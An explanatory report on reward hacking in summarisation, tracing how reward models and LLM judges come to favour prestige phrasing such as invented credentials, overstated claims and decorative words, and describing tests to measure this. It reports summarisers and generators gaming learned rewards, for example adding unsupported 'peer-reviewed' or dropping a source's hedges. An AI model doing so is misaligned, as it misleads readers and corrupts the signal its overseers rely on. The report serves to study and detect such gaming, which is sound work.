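# Reward hacking in summarisation: how stylistic phrases raise reward model scores

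## How a summariser is trained against a learned reward

Automatic summarisation produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its important information. Most current summarisers are language models, programs that generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers often train them in two stages. They first train the model to imitate human-written summaries, then use reinforcement learning to adjust it so that its summaries earn higher scores. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second language model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries.

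A reward model only approximates what people want from a summary, so its score can rise for reasons that have little to do with how well the summary represents the document. For example, phrases that sound authoritative, scholarly or complete can raise the score whether or not the document supports them, and a summariser trained to increase its score can learn to write more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking. No published experiment appears to have followed such phrases through the whole process in a single summariser, so the evidence comes from separate findings about each stage, many of them from tasks other than summarisation.

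### One survey, two summaries

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A document (the source) reports a survey at one hospital, in which 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts. Summary A contains exactly that information. Summary B reads: "A landmark peer-reviewed study reveals a robust preference for 12-hour shifts among nurses."

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything it states. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) say that a summary contains a hallucination if the source does not support some part of it. Paraphrases and inferences from the source are not hallucinations, so a summary could say "about 62% of the nurses surveyed" if a reader could infer that figure from the source. They call an error intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material in the source, and extrinsic when it adds material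 that is not there.

"Peer-reviewed" is an invented credential, and it is extrinsic because the source doesn't mention peer review. If the survey did go through peer review, the phrase would be true but still unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues are less strict and would accept correct background knowledge if it improves the summary. But over 90% of the extrinsic additions they found were wrong, which is a reason to be strict.

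"Robust preference" is a strengthened claim because it overstates a real result. If the 42 nurses were a random sample of some larger group, the usual 95% interval for the share who prefer long shifts would run from a little under half to about three-quarters, which is hardly robust. B also omits that they all work at one hospital.

Had summary A opened with "Notably", it would have gained a piece of decoration. The word asserts nothing that the source could confirm or contradict, and the summary stays faithful. ("Landmark" looks similar but belongs with the credentials, because it claims a standing for the study that the source never mentions.)

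Prestige phrasing is wording that signals authority, scholarship or importance. It includes invented credentials ("peer-reviewed"), strengthened claims ("robust") and decoration ("notably"). A fact-checker will probably catch an invented credential and may well miss a strengthened claim, while decoration contains no error to find. A reward model can give extra points for all three.

### From imitation to a score

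The standard recipe comes mostly from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a project at OpenAI. The team started with GPT-3-style models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, already trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then trained these models on examples from a filtered dataset of 123,169 Reddit posts, each paired with the "TL;DR" summary its writer had added. A known weakness of the resulting supervised summariser is that imitation training penalises departures from the human-written summary regardless of how much they matter, so inventing a fact counts as the same kind of error as choosing a different synonym.

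To measure quality more directly, the team collected preference data. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources (the current model, earlier models and the original TL;DR) and asked paid labellers which of two was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. They used comparisons instead of marks out of ten because an earlier project from the same laboratory, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Comparisons are noisy too. On a subset that Stiennon and colleagues checked closely, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

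The reward model begins as a copy of the supervised summariser, with a new final layer that outputs one number for a source and a summary together. Training fits that number to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the source, y₁ and y₂ are two summaries of it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for summary y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts r to maximise the probability of the choices that labellers made. Since the formula uses only the difference, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

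Suppose labellers who see many pairs like A and B choose the B-like summary 55 times in 100. The best-fitting scores then put B about 0.2 points ahead. The label records only which summary won, so the formula cannot distinguish a lead due to clarity from one due to sounding like a journal abstract. Any feature that helps predict the label can affect the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives authoritative tone and formatting as examples of features that are easy to learn and that optimisation then exploits, but it does not measure this effect.

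### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which requires no further training. The developer draws n summaries from the supervised summariser, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues used values of n up to 512.

Reinforcement learning changes the summariser itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

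E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_sft)

The policy is π, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the summaries it writes for the sources in the training set. The supervised summariser is π_sft, where "sft" stands for supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_sft. It is the average, over summaries written by π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each summary is under π than under π_sft. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_sft.

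Stiennon and colleagues set the penalty coefficient λ, which they write as β, to 0.05 in their main runs. If the policy has made a summary twenty times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15 points. They use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and to keep summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so the less likely the word "landmark" was under the supervised summariser, the larger the penalty for adding it, whether or not the word is true.

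Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. used, compares each summary's reward with the reward predicted by a separate value network, and makes summaries that score better than predicted more probable in small, capped steps. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) has no value network. It samples several summaries of the same source and makes those that score above the group's average more probable, measuring the difference from the average in standard deviations.

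GRPO is now common in work on summarisers, with many kinds of reward. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines it with a reward for matching the topics of the sources and another for length. The summariser in *SUMONE* (2026) condenses the history that an AI agent has to remember. Another model tries to rebuild hidden parts of that history from the summary, and an LLM judge, which is a general large language model prompted to act as a judge, scores the result for precision and recall. As a precaution against reward hacking, the developers included a length penalty in the reward before training started, because they expected the summariser to keep almost everything without one. This report uses "scorer" to mean either a reward model or an LLM judge.

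The method works. People preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The learned policies wrote longer summaries, which explains some of their advantage, but after a correction for length the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of its comparisons. Much harder optimisation against an earlier reward model, however, made summaries worse.

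### What the learned reward replaced

Before learned rewards, developers trained summarisers on ROUGE, a family of metrics that count how many words and short word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that early work on reinforcement learning for text generation used such overlap metrics as the reward, and the models learned to produce text that scored highly but was not fluent.

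Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that ROUGE is a weak signal of summary quality. They took 500 news articles with five summaries each, all rated by crowd workers, and tested how well various metrics ranked the summaries. ROUGE's rank correlation with the human ratings was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version. More than half of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good were not good by the human ratings. A reward learned from those ratings reached a correlation of 0.505 without using a reference summary.

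They then trained the same summariser once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward. The version trained on the learned reward had slightly lower ROUGE scores but a higher average human rating, 2.20 compared with 1.75 on a three-point scale. That comparison covers only 20 documents and three raters. Stiennon and colleagues also found, in a much larger dataset, that ROUGE matched human preferences poorly. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, and about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on pairs from a policy trained on human feedback.

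So there were good reasons for the change, but a correlation of 0.505 leaves plenty of room for other influences on the score. ROUGE also had an accidental advantage, because words like "landmark" or "robust" don't raise the score unless the reference contains them, and unmatched words lower it slightly in versions that account for precision. A learned reward responds to the whole sentence, so tone can affect the score. The reward for the dialogue summariser in *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) still includes ROUGE, along with a measure of similarity in meaning, a length term and a reward model.

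### Reward hacking and hallucination

Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the score was meant to measure. Formal definitions tend to be narrower. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) repeats one from Skalse and colleagues, in which a proxy, the score that stands in for the real goal, is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Almost no reward model for summaries could meet that standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that requires more damage before a proxy counts as hackable. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the policy training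 started from.

The choice of definition matters for prestige phrasing. A policy might cover the source better than the supervised summariser did, but also write "robust" where the source describes a modest majority. By Laidlaw and colleagues' test, this may not count as hacking, since the summaries are better on balance. A habit of writing "notably" would not count either, because it doesn't affect faithfulness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising proxy with falling task performance as the working sign of hacking, but adds that an exploit can also leave quality unchanged or be present from the start. This broader definition is more useful here because it covers reward gained from decorative wording as well as from false claims.

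Hallucination is different from reward hacking and can happen without a reward. The systems that Maynez and colleagues studied had learned by imitation alone, and more than 70% of their one-sentence summaries of BBC articles contained something the article did not support. The training data was probably part of the cause. The reference summaries were the journalists' opening sentences, which often contain true information that appears nowhere else in the article, so a summariser that imitates them learns to add information.

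*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination back to the first training on raw text. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, a model fitted to entirely error-free text will still produce some errors. The clearest case is facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Rewards matter afterwards, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which favours guessing. Hallucination therefore survives later training that might have removed it. This means the two problems are not fully separate, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) likewise allows for causes in initial training, in later training and at the moment of use.

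An unsupported "peer-reviewed" in a finished summary does not prove reward hacking, because the supervised summariser may already have been writing it. It would suggest the reward is responsible if the reward model scores the same summary higher with the phrase added, and if the phrase becomes more common as optimisation continues. If a supervised summariser writes an unsupported "peer-reviewed" in 2 summaries out of 100, and the same model writes it in 15 after reinforcement learning, the reward is the likely cause of the other 13. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* suggests a similar subtraction for whole policies, which takes the gap between proxy and true performance and subtracts the initial gap. That requires both measures to be on a common scale, which a reward model's score and a rate of faithfulness are not. Counting phrases is cruder but avoids this problem.

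## How a preference for phrasing enters the training data

A phrase can predict which summary raters choose, either because raters like the phrase itself or because it tends to appear in summaries they choose for other reasons. Statisticians call the second case confounding. In both cases, a reward model can learn to give higher scores to summaries that contain the phrase.

### Raters who like the words

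*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether raters prefer certain wording. Juzek and Ward suspected that language models overuse words such as "underscore" because the people who rate outputs during training slightly prefer those words. They tested this with scientific abstracts, which resemble summaries, but the raters had no source to compare them with.

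To find suspect words, the researchers took 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, all published in 2020, before the popular chatbots were released. They cut each abstract in half and had two versions of a small Meta model continue it. The first, Llama 3.2-3B Base, has had no training on human preferences. The second, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, was trained on them through Direct Preference Optimisation, a method that fits a model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each version produced a little over two million words. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, although the Base figure amounts to only one or two uses in all of its text. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more frequent in Instruct's text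 than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

This comparison does not isolate preference training, because Instruct was also trained in instruction-following and safety. Juzek and Ward reply that neither is known to promote particular words. Some words are also on the list by accident, such as "radar", which appears because several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct's output stayed on topic when Base's did not.

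They then tested whether people prefer text with more of these words. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. Juzek and Ward scored every version by adding up how much each of its words had increased in use between Base and Instruct. They discarded versions containing any of 21 words already known as signs of AI writing, such as "delve", and picked the 30 pairs of similar length with the widest gap in score. The higher-scoring abstracts averaged 105 words and the lower-scoring ones 104.

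Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs, plus five items that checked attention and English. Of the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks, 52.4% favoured the richer version and 47.6% favoured the other. In the Bradley-Terry formula, all the suspect words in an abstract together therefore give a lead of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10 points.

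The effect is so small that the choice of statistical test matters. A chi-square test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. The z-score they report for it (z = 33.2) compares the preference with zero, but the relevant comparison is with one half. The same figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so the difference could well be due to chance.

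The study has other limits. Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of their recruits, mostly for missing an instruction hidden in the middle of a text. They cite similar rates from other online studies. But people who skim may be the ones who rely most on familiar words, and a company collecting preference data may not catch them all. Each pair also differed in many words, so the result doesn't show the effect of any single phrase. "Nuanced" was the only word they looked at separately, and it went the other way. Participants chose the richer version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% when it did not. Perhaps the word stood out as a sign of AI writing, but they had not planned this comparison.

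Juzek and Ward's earlier experiment, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found even less evidence of a preference. In it, 201 participants in India compared abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 had written with and without words from a list of 21. The 607 ratings showed no significant preference overall, and abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence lost about 58% of their comparisons. The design probably hurt the abstracts with the listed words, because ChatGPT had to include words like "surpasses" whether or not they suited the study. Together, the two experiments make a slight preference for this vocabulary plausible, but neither establishes it, and it may disappear once raters recognise a word as typical of AI writing.

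There is better evidence that raters dislike hedging, and some of it comes from summaries. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets, including OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, for expressions of certainty ("I'm sure") and uncertainty ("I think"). Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the texts raters rejected than in those they chose (2.95% against 2.72%), and so were expressions of uncertainty (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts less often than plain or emphatic ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar bias against hedging in reward models.

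This suggests that deleting a "may" would raise a summary's score more than adding a "definitely". For example, changing "long shifts may reduce errors" to "long shifts reduce errors" strengthens the claim without adding any word that expresses certainty. However, Zhou and colleagues pooled the four datasets, so the figures for summaries alone could differ. Hedged texts may also have lost for other reasons, such as being worse answers.

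### Errors that confident wording hides

Wording can also affect a label by changing what a rater notices. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* on three tasks, including news summarisation. Five language models wrote outputs normally and under hidden style instructions, including one to be authoritative and persuasive and another to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 more carefully. An output counted as unfaithful if it misrepresented or changed information in the request, which for a summary includes the article. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

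| Style | Unfaithful: crowdworkers | Unfaithful: researchers | Factually wrong: crowdworkers | Factually wrong: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors as the text became more confident, while the researchers found more. Crowdworkers reported about a seventh of the unfaithful outputs that the researchers' rate implies when the text was authoritative, and more than half when it was cautious.

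The researchers' figures are rough. They checked about 60 outputs for each of the five styles, which gives a standard error of around five percentage points, so the rise from 15.2% to 19.3% may be chance. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis. The crowdworkers' figures are based on about five times as many outputs, and the decline in those figures matters most here because reward models learn from labels like theirs.

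The other two styles varied how difficult the language was, which made no significant difference to the number of factual errors crowdworkers reported. If that holds for summaries, a confident phrase such as "robust evidence" may do more to hide an error than difficult language such as "multifactorial aetiology".

Errors that raters notice may also have little effect on a summary's rating. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to rate overall quality and another to mark errors, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing the task lowered ratings the most, while unfaithfulness and factual errors lowered them much less. More assertive outputs tended to receive higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but this could be because raters rewarded the tone or because better outputs sounded more assured.

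### The cost of checking a source

Raters miss these errors partly because finding them is slow. A rater can judge tone by reading only the two summaries, but to judge faithfulness they also have to read the source, find the passage behind each claim and compare the wording. An invented credential takes even longer to catch, because the rater has to search the whole document to confirm that it never mentions peer review.

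To catch participants who answered too fast, Juzek and Ward assumed that reading a text takes at least 225 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per character. By that rule, two summaries of 600 characters each take about half a minute to read, while a report of 60,000 characters takes 25 minutes. The difference in reading time between source and summaries is much smaller for a Reddit post of the kind Stiennon and colleagues used, so their data may understate the problem for long documents.

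Checking costs more money too. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to give a pair of outputs an overall rating and £0.60 to check the pair for errors, and told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google when checking. The crowdworkers still missed most of the factual errors, and they agreed with one another less about factual errors than about anything else. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 for refusals, which are obvious.

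A rater who earns a fixed amount per comparison therefore has a reason to judge texts by their surface features. Juzek and Ward suggest that rushed raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, since spotting a word is quicker than assessing an argument. They did not test this, but their attention checks lend it some support. Of the 400 participants, 158 failed the checks, even though the texts were only about 100 words long and the pay averaged $15 an hour.

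### A bonus for a phrase that nobody prefers

A phrase can raise a summary's reward model score even if every rater is indifferent to it. Suppose raters care only about faithfulness, and exactly one summary in each of 1,000 pairs contains the word "notably". That summary is the more faithful one in 700 pairs, where it wins 80% of the time, and the less faithful one in the other 300, where it wins 20% of the time. Summaries containing "notably" therefore win 620 of the 1,000 pairs.

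| Summary containing "notably" | Pairs | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| More faithful than its rival | 700 | 560 |
| Less faithful than its rival | 300 | 60 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 |

Raters chose the more faithful summary 80% of the time, whichever summary contained "notably", so the word did not affect their choices. But the summary containing it won 62% of all pairs. A reward model that could detect only the word would best fit these labels by giving it a bonus of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 points. This is nearly five times the lead that Juzek and Ward's participants gave to an abstract full of suspect words.

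A reward model that could also judge faithfulness perfectly would give the more faithful summary a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39 points, and would give no bonus for "notably". Real reward models fall between this and a model that cannot judge faithfulness at all. If the model identifies the more faithful summary correctly in 75% of pairs and its mistakes are random, the best-fitting bonus for "notably" is still 0.41. At 90%, the bonus is 0.24. The word keeps part of its bonus as long as it carries information about faithfulness that the reward model cannot get from the rest of the text.

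The 700 to 300 split is invented, but a similar one could arise in practice because preference data usually mixes outputs from several models. If the stronger models write more faithful summaries in a more polished style, polish will predict the preferred summary. This prediction fails once a policy learns to add polish to any summary, faithful or not.

Chatbot data shows a similar pattern for jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset that developers had used to train several reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The team then built controlled pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked people to judge them. The features tested were jargon, length, list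 formatting, flattery and vagueness. On average, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

People tended to dislike these features slightly when little else differed, while the reward model scored them higher. One explanation is that people preferred jargon-heavy answers in the training data for some other reason, such as thoroughness, and the reward model learned to reward the jargon. The evidence is not proof, because different people judged the two sets of pairs and the correlations are averages over five features.

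*WorldPM* (2025), a study of reward models trained on very large amounts of preference data, found a gap in the same direction. Human choices did correlate with style, but the models' predictions correlated with it more strongly. The models relied less on style as they grew and saw more data. One would expect this from the "notably" example, since a reward model that judges content better has less need to use style as a stand-in for it.

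At least one reward model trained partly on summarisation comparisons gives a large bonus for style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label thousands of dialogues for features such as helpfulness and eloquence, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score with the others held fixed. Eloquence added 1.40 points, where scores ranged from about −7 to 7. This fell to 0.81 after further training on preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. The method cannot separate a preference for eloquence from confounding, and the bonus may differ for summaries because it was measured on dialogues.

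### Labelling errors, coincidences and gaps

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) describe three ways a learned reward comes to favour a bad pattern: systematic labelling errors, naturally occurring correlations in the data, and kinds of text the data does not cover. They demonstrate each by training small text generators with reinforcement learning.

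The experiment on labelling errors used Sudoku, where a computer can check every answer. The generator received the first part of a grid and had to write the rest. The reward came from a classifier trained on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Among those labelled valid, the team planted 500 invalid grids that all ended in 7, and no other grid in the data ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out examples, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the team tested. A generator trained against this classifier soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, compared with 74.7% for a generator trained by imitation.

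Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers made this kind of systematic error, because they were more likely to miss mistakes in confident text. The Sudoku case is much more extreme because the final 7 appeared only in mislabelled grids, so nothing in the data counted against it. "Robust" appears in many summaries that raters judge correctly, and those labels should limit how much the word raises the score.

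In an experiment on Chinese-to-English translation, some words and phrases were naturally correlated with being error-free. Expert annotators had marked errors in a set of translations, and Pang and colleagues trained a scorer to predict whether each token was free of error. The experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), mainly because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. After reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the generator's translations contained one. In another run the favoured word was "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data but was error-free about 95% of the time. The generator produced sentences in which countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run, "in accordance with" became common.

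The scorer seems to have learned that wording like "conduct" and "in accordance with" is safe, though no annotator had expressed a liking for it. The generator then used such wording where it made no sense. This is the "notably" example with real experts and real text, and "in accordance with" is about the closest these experiments come to prestige phrasing. The translation scorer judged each token separately, whereas a reward model for summaries gives one score to the whole text, so a stray phrase has less direct influence on that score.

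In the experiment on gaps in the data, a summariser had to write a summary that every article in a group supported. Its reward came from a faithfulness classifier that was 79% accurate. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long. After training, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs were two tokens or shorter. An almost empty summary contains little that could be unfaithful, and the classifier's training data included none labelled as unacceptable.

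A summariser could exploit the lack of training examples with many prestige words. Raters may see many summaries with one "landmark" or "robust" but hardly any with five such words in a sentence. The reward model could then learn a small bonus for the first word but would have little data on how to score the fifth. Pang and colleagues did not test this, but they found something similar when they trained a translation model against BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. BLEURT's training data contained very few highly repetitive translations, and it gave them about the same scores as normal ones.

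### Whose preference the reward model learns

If people choose polished summaries, the resulting bonus is arguably not an error, because summaries are written for people and being pleasant to read is part of being good. On this view, a reward model should count a 52% preference for a certain vocabulary as weak but legitimate evidence of quality.

The people who rate a model's text are often not the people who read it. Juzek and Ward point out that preference data often comes from young workers in the Global South, while complaints about "delve" come mostly from the Global North. A popular theory is that the overused words are more common in the raters' own varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, but Juzek and Ward's 2024 study found no support for this in a corpus of national varieties. The raters' age could still explain the preference, because most of the words were already becoming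 more common before chatbots arrived. The task could also explain it, if people who skim unfamiliar text use certain words as a shortcut. In that case, raters might not prefer those words outside work.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further, arguing that many labels record no preference at all. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. In the preference data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgements about values, where one would expect this problem, but annotators also seem likely to form an opinion on the spot when choosing between two nearly identical abstracts in an unfamiliar field.

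People like authoritative wording partly because of what it tells them. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening was confident and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. Similarly, readers like to see "peer-reviewed" because it means that someone has checked the study, and they lose that reason if nobody has. Hosking and colleagues found a related effect in raters: those who had to check for errors gave overall ratings that followed the errors more closely than other raters' did. Raters and readers may disagree about "nuanced", but neither group benefits from an invented credential or from "robust" when the numbers don't support it.

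The objection to training away phrases that readers enjoy is strongest for decorative words like "notably", which mislead nobody. But pairwise labels don't capture the effect of repetition. A rater judges one pair at a time and may find the word mildly pleasing in each, while someone who reads summaries every day sees it in all of them.

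## Which phrases reward models and LLM judges favour, and how this is tested

Preference data can show that summaries with a certain phrase tend to win comparisons, but not how much a particular reward model has learned to reward that phrase. To measure this, researchers score a summary with the model, add the phrase and score it again. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning two texts that differ only in one chosen feature.

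### Adding one phrase at a time

The test has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred sources, each with a faithful summary.
2. Add the phrase to each summary and change nothing else. If a summary already contains the phrase, remove it instead.
3. Score both versions against the source.
4. Subtract the score without the phrase from the score with it, and average the differences over all the sources.

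A positive average means that the phrase raises scores, and a negative average means that it lowers them. The same test works for an LLM judge that gives scores. If the judge compares two texts instead, the researcher shows it each pair in both orders, because the order can affect its choice, and counts how often the version with the phrase wins. If the phrase has no effect, that version wins half the time. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) found that short added phrases inflate LLM judges' scores of summaries, but have less effect when the judge compares two summaries.

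The test needs many sources because the same phrase may raise one summary's score and lower another's. Suppose these differences in score have a standard deviation of one point. With 100 sources, the average has a standard error of 0.1 points, which is too large to detect the 0.10-point lead implied by Juzek and Ward's ratings. With 400 sources, the standard error falls to 0.05 points, and that lead would be barely detectable.

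Applied to the nurse survey, the test starts from summary A: "At one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts."

| Edited summary | Kind of phrase | Ideal change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "Overall, at one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts." | Plain filler, as a control | About zero |
| "Notably, at one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts." | Decoration | Same as the control |
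| "At one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses showed a robust preference for 12-hour shifts." | Strengthened claim | A clear drop |
| "In a peer-reviewed study at one hospital, 26 of 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts." | Invented credential | A clear drop |

The control is needed because every added phrase also makes the summary longer, and many reward models respond to length. As the last column shows, a score change of zero is correct for "notably" but a failure for "peer-reviewed", because it means the reward model has not penalised an unsupported claim.

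For phrases that claim credentials, such as "peer-reviewed", it helps to run the test separately on sources that mention peer review and sources that do not. A reward model that checks the phrase against the source should give very different results for the two groups. If the phrase raises the score by the same amount in both, the reward model is responding to the phrase alone.

A short script can insert "notably", but features such as jargon affect whole sentences, so researchers usually use a language model to rewrite the text. The model may also change other things. To control for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. GPT-4o's general habits should appear in both versions and roughly cancel out.

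### Scoring a summary against the wrong source

The second test pairs the same summary with a different document. A summary of the nurse survey is useless as a summary of a report on library opening hours, so it should lose nearly all its score when paired with that report.

The loss is hard to measure because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same source. Summary A's score against the nurse survey is therefore not strictly comparable with its score against the library report. A safer method is to include a correct summary of the library report and check that it scores much higher than summary A against that report.

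The swap can also show whether a phrase's bonus depends on the source. Suppose adding "robust" to summary A raises its score by 0.2 points when the source is the nurse survey. If the word adds the same 0.2 points when the source is the library report, its bonus does not depend on the evidence in either document.

A reward model can pass an easy document swap by matching topics, because a report on libraries is unlikely to mention nurses. A harder version uses a second nurse survey, identical except that 16 of the 42 nurses preferred 12-hour shifts. Only one number in Summary A conflicts with that survey, but it makes the main finding wrong. A reward model that misses this error will probably also fail to detect that "robust" overstates a modest majority.

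### Checks on an early summarisation reward model

Stiennon and colleagues ran several related checks on the reward models they trained in 2020, using real summaries. They mostly changed the summaries' content and did not insert prestige phrases.

In one check, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 79.4% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time. A separate group of people judging the same pairs chose the improved version 84.1% of the time. In another check, the team reversed the roles of the people in a summary, so that whoever had done something now had it done to them. The smaller model scored the original summary higher than the reversed one 92.9% of the time, and the larger model did so 97.2% of the time. This check resembles the harder source swap, because almost all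 the words in the reversed summary still match the source but the facts do not.

These results show that the reward models took the source into account and judged more than surface polish. But a model that is very good at catching gross errors, such as swapping the people in a story, can still miss much smaller ones, such as turning "most nurses" into "a robust preference".

The same checks exposed a weakness more relevant to added phrases. When an edit made a summary both better and shorter, the larger reward model favoured the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Deleting an unsupported "peer-reviewed" is an edit of this type. The team also tested shuffled sentences and artificial summaries, and the reward models sometimes favoured poor artificial summaries.

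### Hedges lose points

The most consistent finding about wording in current reward models is that they penalise hedging. In *One Bias After Another*, a Stanford team tested five openly available reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. They used general-knowledge, reasoning and maths questions instead of summaries because these have known answers. They compared scores for the same answer when it followed "The answer is" and when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

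They argued that a reward model able to answer the question should rank four versions in this order: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. Hedging makes a correct answer slightly worse and a wrong one slightly better. All five models instead scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging correct answers also caused some to score below wrong ones, lowering the models' accuracy at picking out the correct answer by 22.6% on average.

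In a second test, the team labelled the correct answer as low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label earned the highest score. Ideally, a reward model would favour "high" on questions where it could identify the correct answer and a lower label on the rest. The rank correlation between the favoured label and the model's accuracy was 0.35 for the best of the five models and about zero for the oldest. The label a model favoured therefore depended little on whether the confidence was justified.

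The added hedge changes how certain the answer sounds without changing the answer itself, so it is neither purely stylistic nor a false claim. In this test, "I'm not entirely sure" describes the writer's own doubt, whereas "may" in a summary usually reports doubt that the source expresses. A reward model could penalise the first and not the second. If it penalises both, a summariser can raise its score by removing the source's caution.

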